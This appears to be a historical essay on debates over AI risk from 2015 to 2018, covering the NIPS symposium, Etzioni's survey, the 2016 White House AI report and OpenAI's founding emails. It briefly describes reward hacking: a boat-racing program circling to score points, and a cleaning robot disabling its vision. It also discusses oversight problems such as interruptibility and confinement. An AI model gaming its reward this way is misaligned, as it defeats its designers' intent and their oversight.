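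OpenAI researchers later produced a small example of harm without malice when they trained a program to score as many points as it could in a boat-racing game. According to Metz, it did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The program had no human drives, but it did what its designers had rewarded instead of what they wanted. This shows that the mismatch is real, though a program playing a game is very different from a machine that resists being switched off.

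Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was already known for saying that worrying about general AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krakovna (2015) recounts in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that in Montreal he replaced Mars with the star system Alpha Centauri. His main argument was that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so any longer prediction is useless. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London and one of the organisers, replied that the same limit would prevent anyone from ruling out general AI in twenty years.

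Shanahan's reply refutes the claim that AGI must be remote, but it doesn't show that AGI is likely soon, and people with limited money and time still have to decide which possibilities deserve attention. LeCun's view of the problem is consistent with both men's positions. He compared the remaining obstacles to mountains in fog, where a traveller can see a few but can't tell how many lie behind them. He and Ng both thought that the field might enter another "AI winter", a period of stalled research that could last for decades.

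Ng said he was "actually glad" that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it. He thought unemployment was the biggest challenge and argued about it with LeCun, who pointed out that the world had overcome the job losses caused by the steam engine. Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson answered that technology now moves much faster. Nearly every speaker expected AI to disrupt the job market, so employment was a far less divisive subject than AGI.

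Shane Legg of DeepMind said of AI safety, "I think it's both overblown and underemphasized." Krakovna took him to mean that the dangers were not as close as the media made out, but that the research problems deserved far more thought and money. The problems Legg named included how to keep a system's goals stable, how to interrupt it safely, and how to run it in an enclosed environment where it could do no damage outside. He argued that it was better to prepare early for such a large change than to start when "you already need some good answers".

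His tone was calmer than in 2011, when he had called AI his number one risk for the century, and he was now speaking to fellow scientists instead of readers who already shared his concern. His message had not changed much, because he had never said that AGI was only a few years away. He had built a company on the idea of AGI and so had the most to lose from ridicule, but he did not pretend to colleagues that DeepMind was working only on better narrow AI.

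Conn concluded that the speakers agreed safety research should happen and disagreed only about when it should start. That is roughly right, but it overstates their agreement. If AGI is centuries away, starting "later" could mean starting after everyone present had retired.

### Zuckerberg and the "Luddite" award

The symposium's organisers had also worried about harm to the field. In their announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), they urged researchers to join the public debate so as not to "become the victim of it", as they thought had happened in genetic engineering. Others concluded that people should stop raising the alarm.

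In early January 2016 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would build an AI butler for his house. Replying to a reader's comment on Facebook, he added that "some people fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger". TheBlaze's *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg Vows to Create a Real Life Jarvis* (2016) took this as a dig at Elon Musk. Zuckerberg found the danger far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. In February he told a trade conference that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", since most AI only recognised patterns, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). In an interview with the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that machines serve people by default and would continue to "unless we really mess something up".

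People who worried about superintelligence could accept nearly all of that last sentence, because they thought messing something up was quite likely. Zuckerberg also argued that chess computers were good at chess because people had designed them to be, not because the computers had simply learned it. The example was unlucky because weeks earlier DeepMind had revealed AlphaGo, which owed much of its strength at the board game Go to playing against itself.

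Zuckerberg's company used AI to sell advertising and did not want the public to fear the technology. He had also invested his own money in Vicarious, so he objected to the talk of danger, not to the ambition to build AGI. The dispute turned personal in July 2017, when Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a video and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Demis Hassabis told Metz a year later that he found both men's views extreme.

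The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technology, made the same complaint on behalf of industry and with policymakers in mind. Every year it gave a "Luddite Award" for the worst anti-technology idea. The ten nominees that ITIF (2015) announced on 21 December included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against "killer robots" and states that had banned red-light cameras. The alarmists won the public vote with 27 per cent. In announcing the result, ITIF (2016) named Musk and Hawking, though its president, Robert Atkinson, granted that neither man was personally a Luddite. He complained that doomsday scenarios spook "policymakers and the public" and so erode support for research.

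ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a computing society's blog, called the awards "dumb". It pointed out that the previous year's winners were states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so ITIF had sided with Musk's company a year before it condemned him.

ITIF's funders have an obvious stake in the subject. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past year. But the list dates from 2026 and doesn't show who funded ITIF's work in 2015. It also includes Anthropic, whose leaders warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and Musk's SpaceX, so ITIF evidently did not adopt the views of all its donors on AI risk.

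Early evidence did not support Atkinson's prediction. In the year of the warnings, attendance at NIPS almost doubled to nearly 4,000. In the week of the Montreal symposium, Musk and others launched OpenAI with pledges of $1 billion. Fear of AI had led some rich people to spend more on it. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but nobody produced evidence that a government or company had cut its AI budget because of them.

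### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni tried to use data to settle how far off superintelligence was. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had chosen for their long and significant contributions to AI. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent.

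| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He combined the last two groups and concluded that, for about 92 per cent of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's headline went further, saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

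In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's main criticism of Etzioni's survey was that it had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had himself answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, and was annoyed that Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Most experts also think the worst effects of climate change are decades away, but few conclude that people should ignore it. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the same results could have been reported under a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

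They also denied that Bostrom's case depended on superintelligence arriving soon. He had written that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts he surveyed underestimated the chance of a late arrival. Only 29 researchers from a list of the 100 most cited in AI had answered that earlier survey, and more than half of them saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. That question was more relevant to the dispute over risk than Etzioni's.

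Dafoe and Russell were right that a forecast of dates cannot show whether experts see a danger. But Etzioni's figures did undercut the newspapers and celebrities who made superintelligence sound imminent. In a friendly reply, Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not change his mind. At a conference in March 2018 he said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Russell, Legg and Hassabis were all AI scientists who shared the worry, so at best he could claim that few of their colleagues did.

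A quarter of the fellows had answered "never", and others held similar views. A major 2016 report from AI100, Stanford University's long-term study of AI, stated that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". A *Book review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's surprise that AI researchers themselves would now call such AI impossible. He and Dafoe liked to warn against that kind of confidence with the example of Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

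### "Far off", ten years later

The sceptics soon had reason to doubt their sense of timing. On 27 January 2016, seven weeks after the Montreal symposium, DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. According to Metz, even top researchers had expected this to take another decade, and LeCun had said two weeks earlier that such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo was still narrow AI, so a sceptic could fairly say that it proved little about AGI.

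In 2016 Etzioni often pointed out that no team had scored above 60 per cent on a science test for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, as Inverse reported. His own institute's program, Aristo, scored more than 90 per cent on the multiple-choice part of such a test in 2019. He then proposed a broader set of warning signs that AGI was near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

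Language models have since mastered the pronoun puzzles. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but not everywhere a person can drive. In medicine, AI still works mostly alongside doctors. AI models write a good deal of software and have helped mathematicians prove new results.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and AI has advanced much further in scientific creativity than most researchers expected in 2016. The fellows who unanimously ruled out superintelligence within ten years were probably still right, because the definition demands so much. But "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and the comparison to Alpha Centauri were both poor descriptions of what was coming.

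Progress in AI has not ended the argument about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by LeCun. Faster progress gave LeCun little reason to change his mind, because his argument in Montreal had depended less on how soon advanced AI would arrive than on his belief that machines would have no drive to harm anyone.

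## The White House inquiry into AI, 2016

By the spring of 2016, researchers and company founders had been arguing about superintelligence for nearly two years, but the US government had said little about it. On 3 May the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced a series of public workshops on AI and a committee of officials from across the government to study its benefits and risks. By mid-October OSTP had held the workshops, collected written comments from the public, and published its conclusions. The comments and conclusions are both public, so readers can compare what people worried about AGI asked for with what the government decided.

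### Workshops and written comments

Ed Felten, a computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer, led the work with Terah Lyons, a policy adviser. They planned four workshops. The Computing Community Consortium's *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post by one of the co-hosts, lists their subjects as law and policy (in Seattle), social good (Washington), safety and control (Pittsburgh) and economic effects (New York). Officials later counted a fifth, an event at Stanford University during a summit for entrepreneurs. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

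The organisers of the Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June had nearer problems than AGI in mind. The announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Public Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of a self-driving car driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Such a car would be harder to make safe if it kept changing its behaviour through learning, and harder still if it had to deal with other machines that were also learning.

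Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the speakers. He was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere that used a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, an error known as reward hacking. Nick Bostrom feared a similar problem in a superintelligence given the wrong goal, but even people who thought superintelligence absurd could see the problem with the robot.

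On 27 June, the day before the workshop, the government published OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It invited comments of up to 2,000 words by 22 July on eleven topics, from legal questions to training data. The third was "the safety and control issues for AI", and none of the eleven mentioned AGI. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September.

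### What the respondents wanted

Many respondents to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) did not mention AGI. The American College of Radiology asked for guidance on using patients' data. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, warned about bias in software for hiring and policing. Someone signing as "Concerned Truck Driver" feared losing a job to automation. Members of the public who did bring up superhuman machines sometimes had films in mind, including one who asked, "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?"

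MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints passages from fourteen of the responses, including two by MIRI's own staff. MIRI explained that it had chosen material on AI safety and long-term outcomes, so the selection makes AGI look much more central to the inquiry than it was. It is still a useful guide to how the people who discussed AGI disagreed.

Those who wanted the government to prepare for AGI mostly asked it to support research. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four "shovel ready" topics, including how to stop a learning program from resisting interruption and how to work out what people want when they are not perfectly rational. The Future of Life Institute asked for more money for safety and policy research that companies and most universities were likely to neglect. GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, described its product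 as much as it advised on policy. It planned to teach a system small skills step by step so that its behaviour would be more predictable.

Andrew Critch of MIRI thought machine-learning researchers were too used to building something and seeing what happened. He wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. His colleague Nate Soares worried about a machine that pursued its goals "all too well", rather than the conscious machine that rebels in Hollywood films. In the long term, Soares wanted governments to encourage developers to cooperate instead of racing one another. For the time being, he recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because the research could save lives.

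The main scientific societies tried to reassure the government. Stephen Smith wrote on behalf of AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that Bostrom's book and prominent people from other fields had given the public a false picture. The officers of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, complained about "celebrity non-experts". They thought superhuman AI would take decades to arrive, if it ever did. They also warned that people who trusted AI too much might use it where it would fail.

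Business and free-market groups were blunter. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient, an idea Soares had explicitly rejected. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

Technology companies mostly kept to practical safety. Google and its research laboratory X both recommended "Concrete Problems" as a guide to the work needed. But Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, which was then seven months old, wrote that AI would eventually have to understand its users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start on the problem early. Surprisingly, Boeing's respondent, Manuel Beltran, thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He was even more worried that the richest and most powerful people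 might one day copy their brains into software and multiply their influence.

The respondents disagreed much more about AGI than about what the government should do. The paper that Google recommended covered two of Bostrom's four topics, reward hacking and the supervision of systems that people can check only occasionally. Hagemann quoted the Future of Life Institute with approval. AAAI wanted money for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It was also more open to restrictions than MIRI, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

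This agreement makes influence hard to trace. If the government supported research on reward hacking, it could have been following advice from people who expected superintelligence or from people who thought the idea was silly.

### General AI in the October report

The officials answered on 12 October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Felten's subcommittee drafted the report, and the council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents.

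*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* called General AI a "notional future AI system" and defined it by the full range of human cognitive tasks, so a machine would not have to be conscious or do physical work to qualify. The report described a "broad chasm" between such a system and narrow AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

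The evidence the officials cited was less clear than that. In a footnote, they said expert estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere they cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. That figure is hard to reconcile with calling AGI "very unlikely" by 2036.

The officials had reasons to discount early dates. They recalled that Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would win at chess within a decade, when it took forty years, and they cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of past AI predictions. But they also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, which was a reason to be less confident in their own forecast too.

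The officials fairly described the fear of an intelligence explosion, including the possibility of people losing control of their future or dying out. They said that this was a familiar plot in science fiction and that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it. They concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

### The same policies either way

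The officials supported this conclusion by arguing that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified.

If the best policy is the same whether or not superintelligence will be dangerous, officials can adopt it without waiting for Bostrom and his critics to agree. The officials thought that, if the danger is real, the government should start with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, because this will build the ability to handle worse ones. It should also fund research on more capable systems and how to manage them. If the fears are baseless, the existing problems still need attention and long-term research is still worth having.

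The responses gave this argument a good deal of support. MIRI had as much reason as anyone to propose drastic measures, but it asked for research and advised against broad regulation. If MIRI had convinced the government in 2016, the government would have done little that AAAI opposed.

But governments can adopt the same kinds of policy and spend very different amounts on them. The United States spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. An official who took the fears seriously would want a substantial part of that sum to go to safety, while one who dismissed them would want much less. The report did not specify an amount for safety. The officials had also hedged by including research on the challenges of long-term AI among the policies that were supposed to make sense whether or not the fears were justified. Someone certain that superintelligence was impossible would have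 little reason to fund all of that research.

A more serious difficulty is that one of the policies, increasing AI research in general, might be good in one case and harmful in the other. The officials counted faster progress as a benefit. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. But if AGI would be dangerous and nobody yet knew how to control it, speeding up the whole field could leave less time to learn how. To defend the argument, the officials would have had to show that safety research would keep up with other AI research.

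Bill Hibbard had argued since 2002 that the public should control the development of superintelligent machines. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) proposed that people should have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and that the government should look for powerful systems with the kind of effort it devotes to detecting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Few people would support such an expensive and intrusive programme unless they thought AI might become powerful enough to be comparably dangerous.

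Hibbard objected that the officials had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison. He suspected that they knew better and wanted to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence. The officials' doubts about General AI were probably sincere, since they run through the whole report and are consistent with what most AI researchers were telling them. Hibbard's proposal is still a good counterexample. The policies looked the same in 2016 partly because people who feared AGI asked for so little.

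Inspection systems and international agreements also take years to set up. The officials' argument is strongest if AGI is far away and the government can expect plenty of warning. They themselves limited it to the near and medium term, which left open how anyone would know when that period was over.

### Looking for milestones

The officials had asked researchers, at the workshops and in meetings, how the government could recognise milestones in AI, especially any that showed General AI might be approaching. The report's tenth recommendation was that Felten's subcommittee should monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, particularly on milestones. The next two were that the government should watch for milestones in other countries and that companies should tell it when they expected to reach one. The idea of AGI had some influence on these recommendations, since the officials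 gave its possibility as one reason for looking for milestones.

President Barack Obama made the same connection that autumn in an interview with Wired, which MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligent machines, and that it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he expected their children or grandchildren to "figure it out".

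The interview is unusually direct evidence of influence. In it, a president cited concern about AGI as a reason to track benchmarks and named a person who had raised that concern with him. He also assumed that AGI would arrive slowly enough for people to respond, which Bostrom doubted.

The resulting recommendations were weak because they had no deadline or budget, and companies were free to ignore the request for information. The government also had ordinary reasons to follow AI, such as wanting early warning of advances abroad. It would probably have monitored the field even if nobody had talked about AGI, but it would have been less likely to look for signs of General AI.

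The milestones were fairly well chosen. Some researchers suggested a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. This was an odd test for a definition that covered only cognitive tasks. Others would look for a single method that could do what had previously required several. The specific technical advance they suggested most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. The officials gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

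Language models now do all of those language tasks, along with programming and mathematics, using one general method. Robots are still much worse than people at housework. An official who checked the list every year would have had something important to report well before 2036.

### Research funding and the companion plan

The report's thirteenth recommendation was that the government should give priority to basic and long-term AI research. The officials justified it on economic grounds. Companies invest too little in basic research because other firms share the benefits, and the Council of Economic Advisers had found that doubling or tripling research spending in every field would be worth the cost. That reasoning would have led to the same recommendation even if nobody had mentioned AGI, so it probably wasn't another success for the people who wanted to prepare for AGI.

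Another recommendation called for "a mature field of AI safety engineering", in wording close to AAAI's. The officials based it on experience with aircraft, power plants and bridges. They also quoted the cleaning-robot problems from Amodei's paper at length. Some of the paper's authors also worried about much more powerful systems, so their work let the government take up part of the AGI safety agenda without accepting any forecast about AGI.

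The clearest evidence of influence on policy is in a companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Its passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" says that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which they substantially modify their own software without human programmers. The plan calls for research on how to check that such a system still follows its designers' original goals, how to confine it during testing, and how it could learn what its users value. It also calls for the system's values to be provably resistant to changes the system makes to itself.

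That passage uses the ideas and much of the vocabulary of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Problems with self-driving cars or biased hiring software would not have led anyone to write it. The plan's citations on safety include the Future of Life Institute's research priorities and a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk". Another passage treats general AI as a goal worth pursuing, one that would take decades of sustained research to reach. The plan thus encouraged work on building AGI as well as on making it safe.

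Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, co-chaired the task force behind the plan. In 2007 he had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. The plan does not identify who wrote the passage on self-improving AI, so crediting Matheny would be a guess. But at least one senior official already knew the subject well, so concern about such risks did not have to reach the government through public comments.

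The passage committed no money. The planners stated that they were not setting research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own missions and budgets. An agency could cite the plan to support funding research on self-improving AI, but it did not have to fund any.

### Reception and the change of administration

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations about AGI "reasonable", even though the officials had decided that AGI should hardly affect policy. It had asked for research and a serious discussion, and it nominally got both. MIRI relied on donations, so it stood to gain from publicising the White House's interest in its subject and from more interest in its field of research. But its reaction was consistent with its advice to the government that summer, and this counts in favour of its sincerity. It had advised against broad regulation,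 which would have been a much more dramatic victory for it.

The general press reported a different message. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* opened with the benefits of AI and the call for long-term investment, said general intelligence was decades away, and quoted the sentence about "little impact".

Donald Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks after the report came out. Its recommendations did not bind his administration, but the research plan lasted. In September 2018 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked for comments on how to update the plan, and the new version appeared in June 2019. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update to the 2016* (2020), a summary from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the update kept most of the 2016 plan and added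 an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and business.

The strategy on AI safety therefore remained in place after the presidency changed parties. This is only slight evidence that the new administration cared about AGI, since self-improving AI was the subject of one short passage in a plan whose other aims included economic growth and American leadership. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which Obama's officials had asked to watch for milestones, also still existed in 2018. NITRD's notice from that year mentions the subcommittee but does not show whether anyone there was still tracking milestones.

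## OpenAI's founders in public and in private, 2015–2018

Four of the people who launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015 left an unusually full record of what they told one another about AGI. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, chaired OpenAI jointly with Elon Musk. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher formerly at Google, ran its work. Musk quit the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. His lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails, text messages and private notes.

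### From a "Manhattan Project" to the launch statement

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as the journalist Brian Merchant recounts in a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute. On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world but employees would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

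In an email to Musk on 24 June, Altman proposed that the laboratory "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Altman's email is among the trial exhibits that The Verge's reporter Hayden Field listed in 2026 in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

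The founders' public statement in December, reprinted in full in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), was more modest. They wrote that AI might eventually match people on "virtually every intellectual task", that this could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that it was hard to predict when it would happen. They said that once such AI was within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become one. They used the term "human-level AI", never "AGI", and did not mention wanting to build it first.

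The founders were therefore bolder about AGI among themselves than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if AGI had been just a slogan. They also had good reason to be careful in public, because that same week Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng told an audience in Montreal that human-level AI was too vague or too distant to discuss.

OpenAI's legal papers used even more cautious wording. The certificate of incorporation, signed on 8 December and attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, gave the purpose as funding "technology related to artificial intelligence". According to Field's list, the articles of that date already committed OpenAI to making AGI benefit all of humanity, but this does not match the copy in California. The wording about AGI probably comes from a later amendment.

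### A billion dollars and a promise of openness

The founders also thought carefully about their public image. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, saying it should appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. He wanted to present OpenAI as a neutral group that cared about humanity winning rather than any one company. He apparently believed this, but he also called it the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". Musk wanted the text to appeal to the general public as well. On 8 December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

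Musk also wanted to announce much more money than the $100 million the founders had been thinking of, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed $1 billion, insisted that the commitment was real, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI gave that figure in its launch statement and said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

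Musk eventually gave about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash and that people whose names were on the website had not contributed. If both figures are right, OpenAI had received about a twentieth of the advertised $1 billion. The pledge is the clearest case of strategic talk in the record. But a laboratory that sincerely hoped to build AGI would have needed to impress recruits just as much, so the pledge is not evidence that the founders doubted AGI.

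Openness mattered more, because it was in OpenAI's name. The launch statement promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that the work would be "open source and usable by everyone", as Merchant recounts. Three weeks later, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016. He wrote that in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase suddenly, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, if a safe one were harder to build.

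Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He said the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

The public heard part of this quite soon. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker at Wired that OpenAI might one day hold back a potentially dangerous technology, but he left out the part about recruitment. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption that September, it told the US tax authority that it intended to make its research freely available and had no plans to help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

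Researchers who joined because they believed in open science had some reason to feel misled. But Sutskever's email is also good evidence that he was sincere about AGI. If he hadn't believed a hard takeoff could happen, he would have had no reason to plan for one in a private message to colleagues.

### DeepMind's counteroffers

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind had been cornering people at the NIPS conference in Montreal, and he asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* read the message as a sign that DeepMind did not welcome the competition.

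Altman made this claim secondhand, while asking for money. If he was right, DeepMind saw OpenAI as a serious rival in hiring from a small pool of researchers. We would still not know what DeepMind thought of OpenAI's promise to be safer.

An hour later Altman reported that the team was in high spirits and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders' talk of a mission evidently helped them keep staff, but so did money. Brockman later wrote that the founders first offered each member of the founding team $175,000, and that the day after the launch they added $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. The team also received small stakes in Y Combinator's start-ups.

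Some researchers gave up far more pay than others to join OpenAI. Brockman recorded that one had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind, which was less than OpenAI ended up paying in salary alone. Another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Musk admitted in his draft of the launch statement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but in the final version the founders wrote only that the work was difficult.

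### Musk's fear and Sutskever's forecast

Musk, who had once invested in DeepMind, repeatedly expressed fear of it in the emails. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman in February 2016, adding that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier he had put the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10 per cent. In April he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that OpenAI's goal was "developing safe AGI (and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)".

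Musk may have feared DeepMind as a competitor without fearing for humanity. Merchant suggests that he was worried about missing out on a major industry, and the emails are consistent with that. Musk wrote about his stress while approving higher salaries, and a few months after the launch he was impatient for a result that would make "key talent" take notice. But in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote, he told Facebook's researchers over dinner that he thought AI was dangerous. The simplest explanation is that he feared what DeepMind might build and also feared that someone other than him would be in charge of it.

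Sutskever fed this fear, but he also gave Musk, his main donor, a discouraging account of the field. When Musk wondered in February 2016 why AI researchers were taking so long to work out "concepts", Sutskever told him that solving concepts would not be enough. Machines would also have to learn without labelled examples, apply old lessons to new tasks and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He wrote that OpenAI could not build AI yet because "we lack key ideas".

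By 12 July 2017 Sutskever was much more optimistic. In a memo to Musk and Brockman headed "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) later published in its own defence, he argued that the early ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked fast enough computers. He wrote that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, since people lose track of longer experiments, so the available hardware limited what researchers could discover. He expected hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years.

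Sutskever thought some ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or get it to find the deep causes of things, but that researchers would find them once they could run the right experiments. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if somebody had the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of about $12 million, and to increase spending exponentially after that. He believed that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

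This is strong evidence that Sutskever believed what he wrote, though weaker than it looks, because he was writing to Musk, who paid most of the bills, and he ended his list of needs by proposing that they discuss how to get the money. But he also made forecasts that Musk could check, such as that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years, which turned out to be badly wrong. The doubts he had expressed the year before also make it more likely that he was reporting what he thought each time.

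### The quarrel over control

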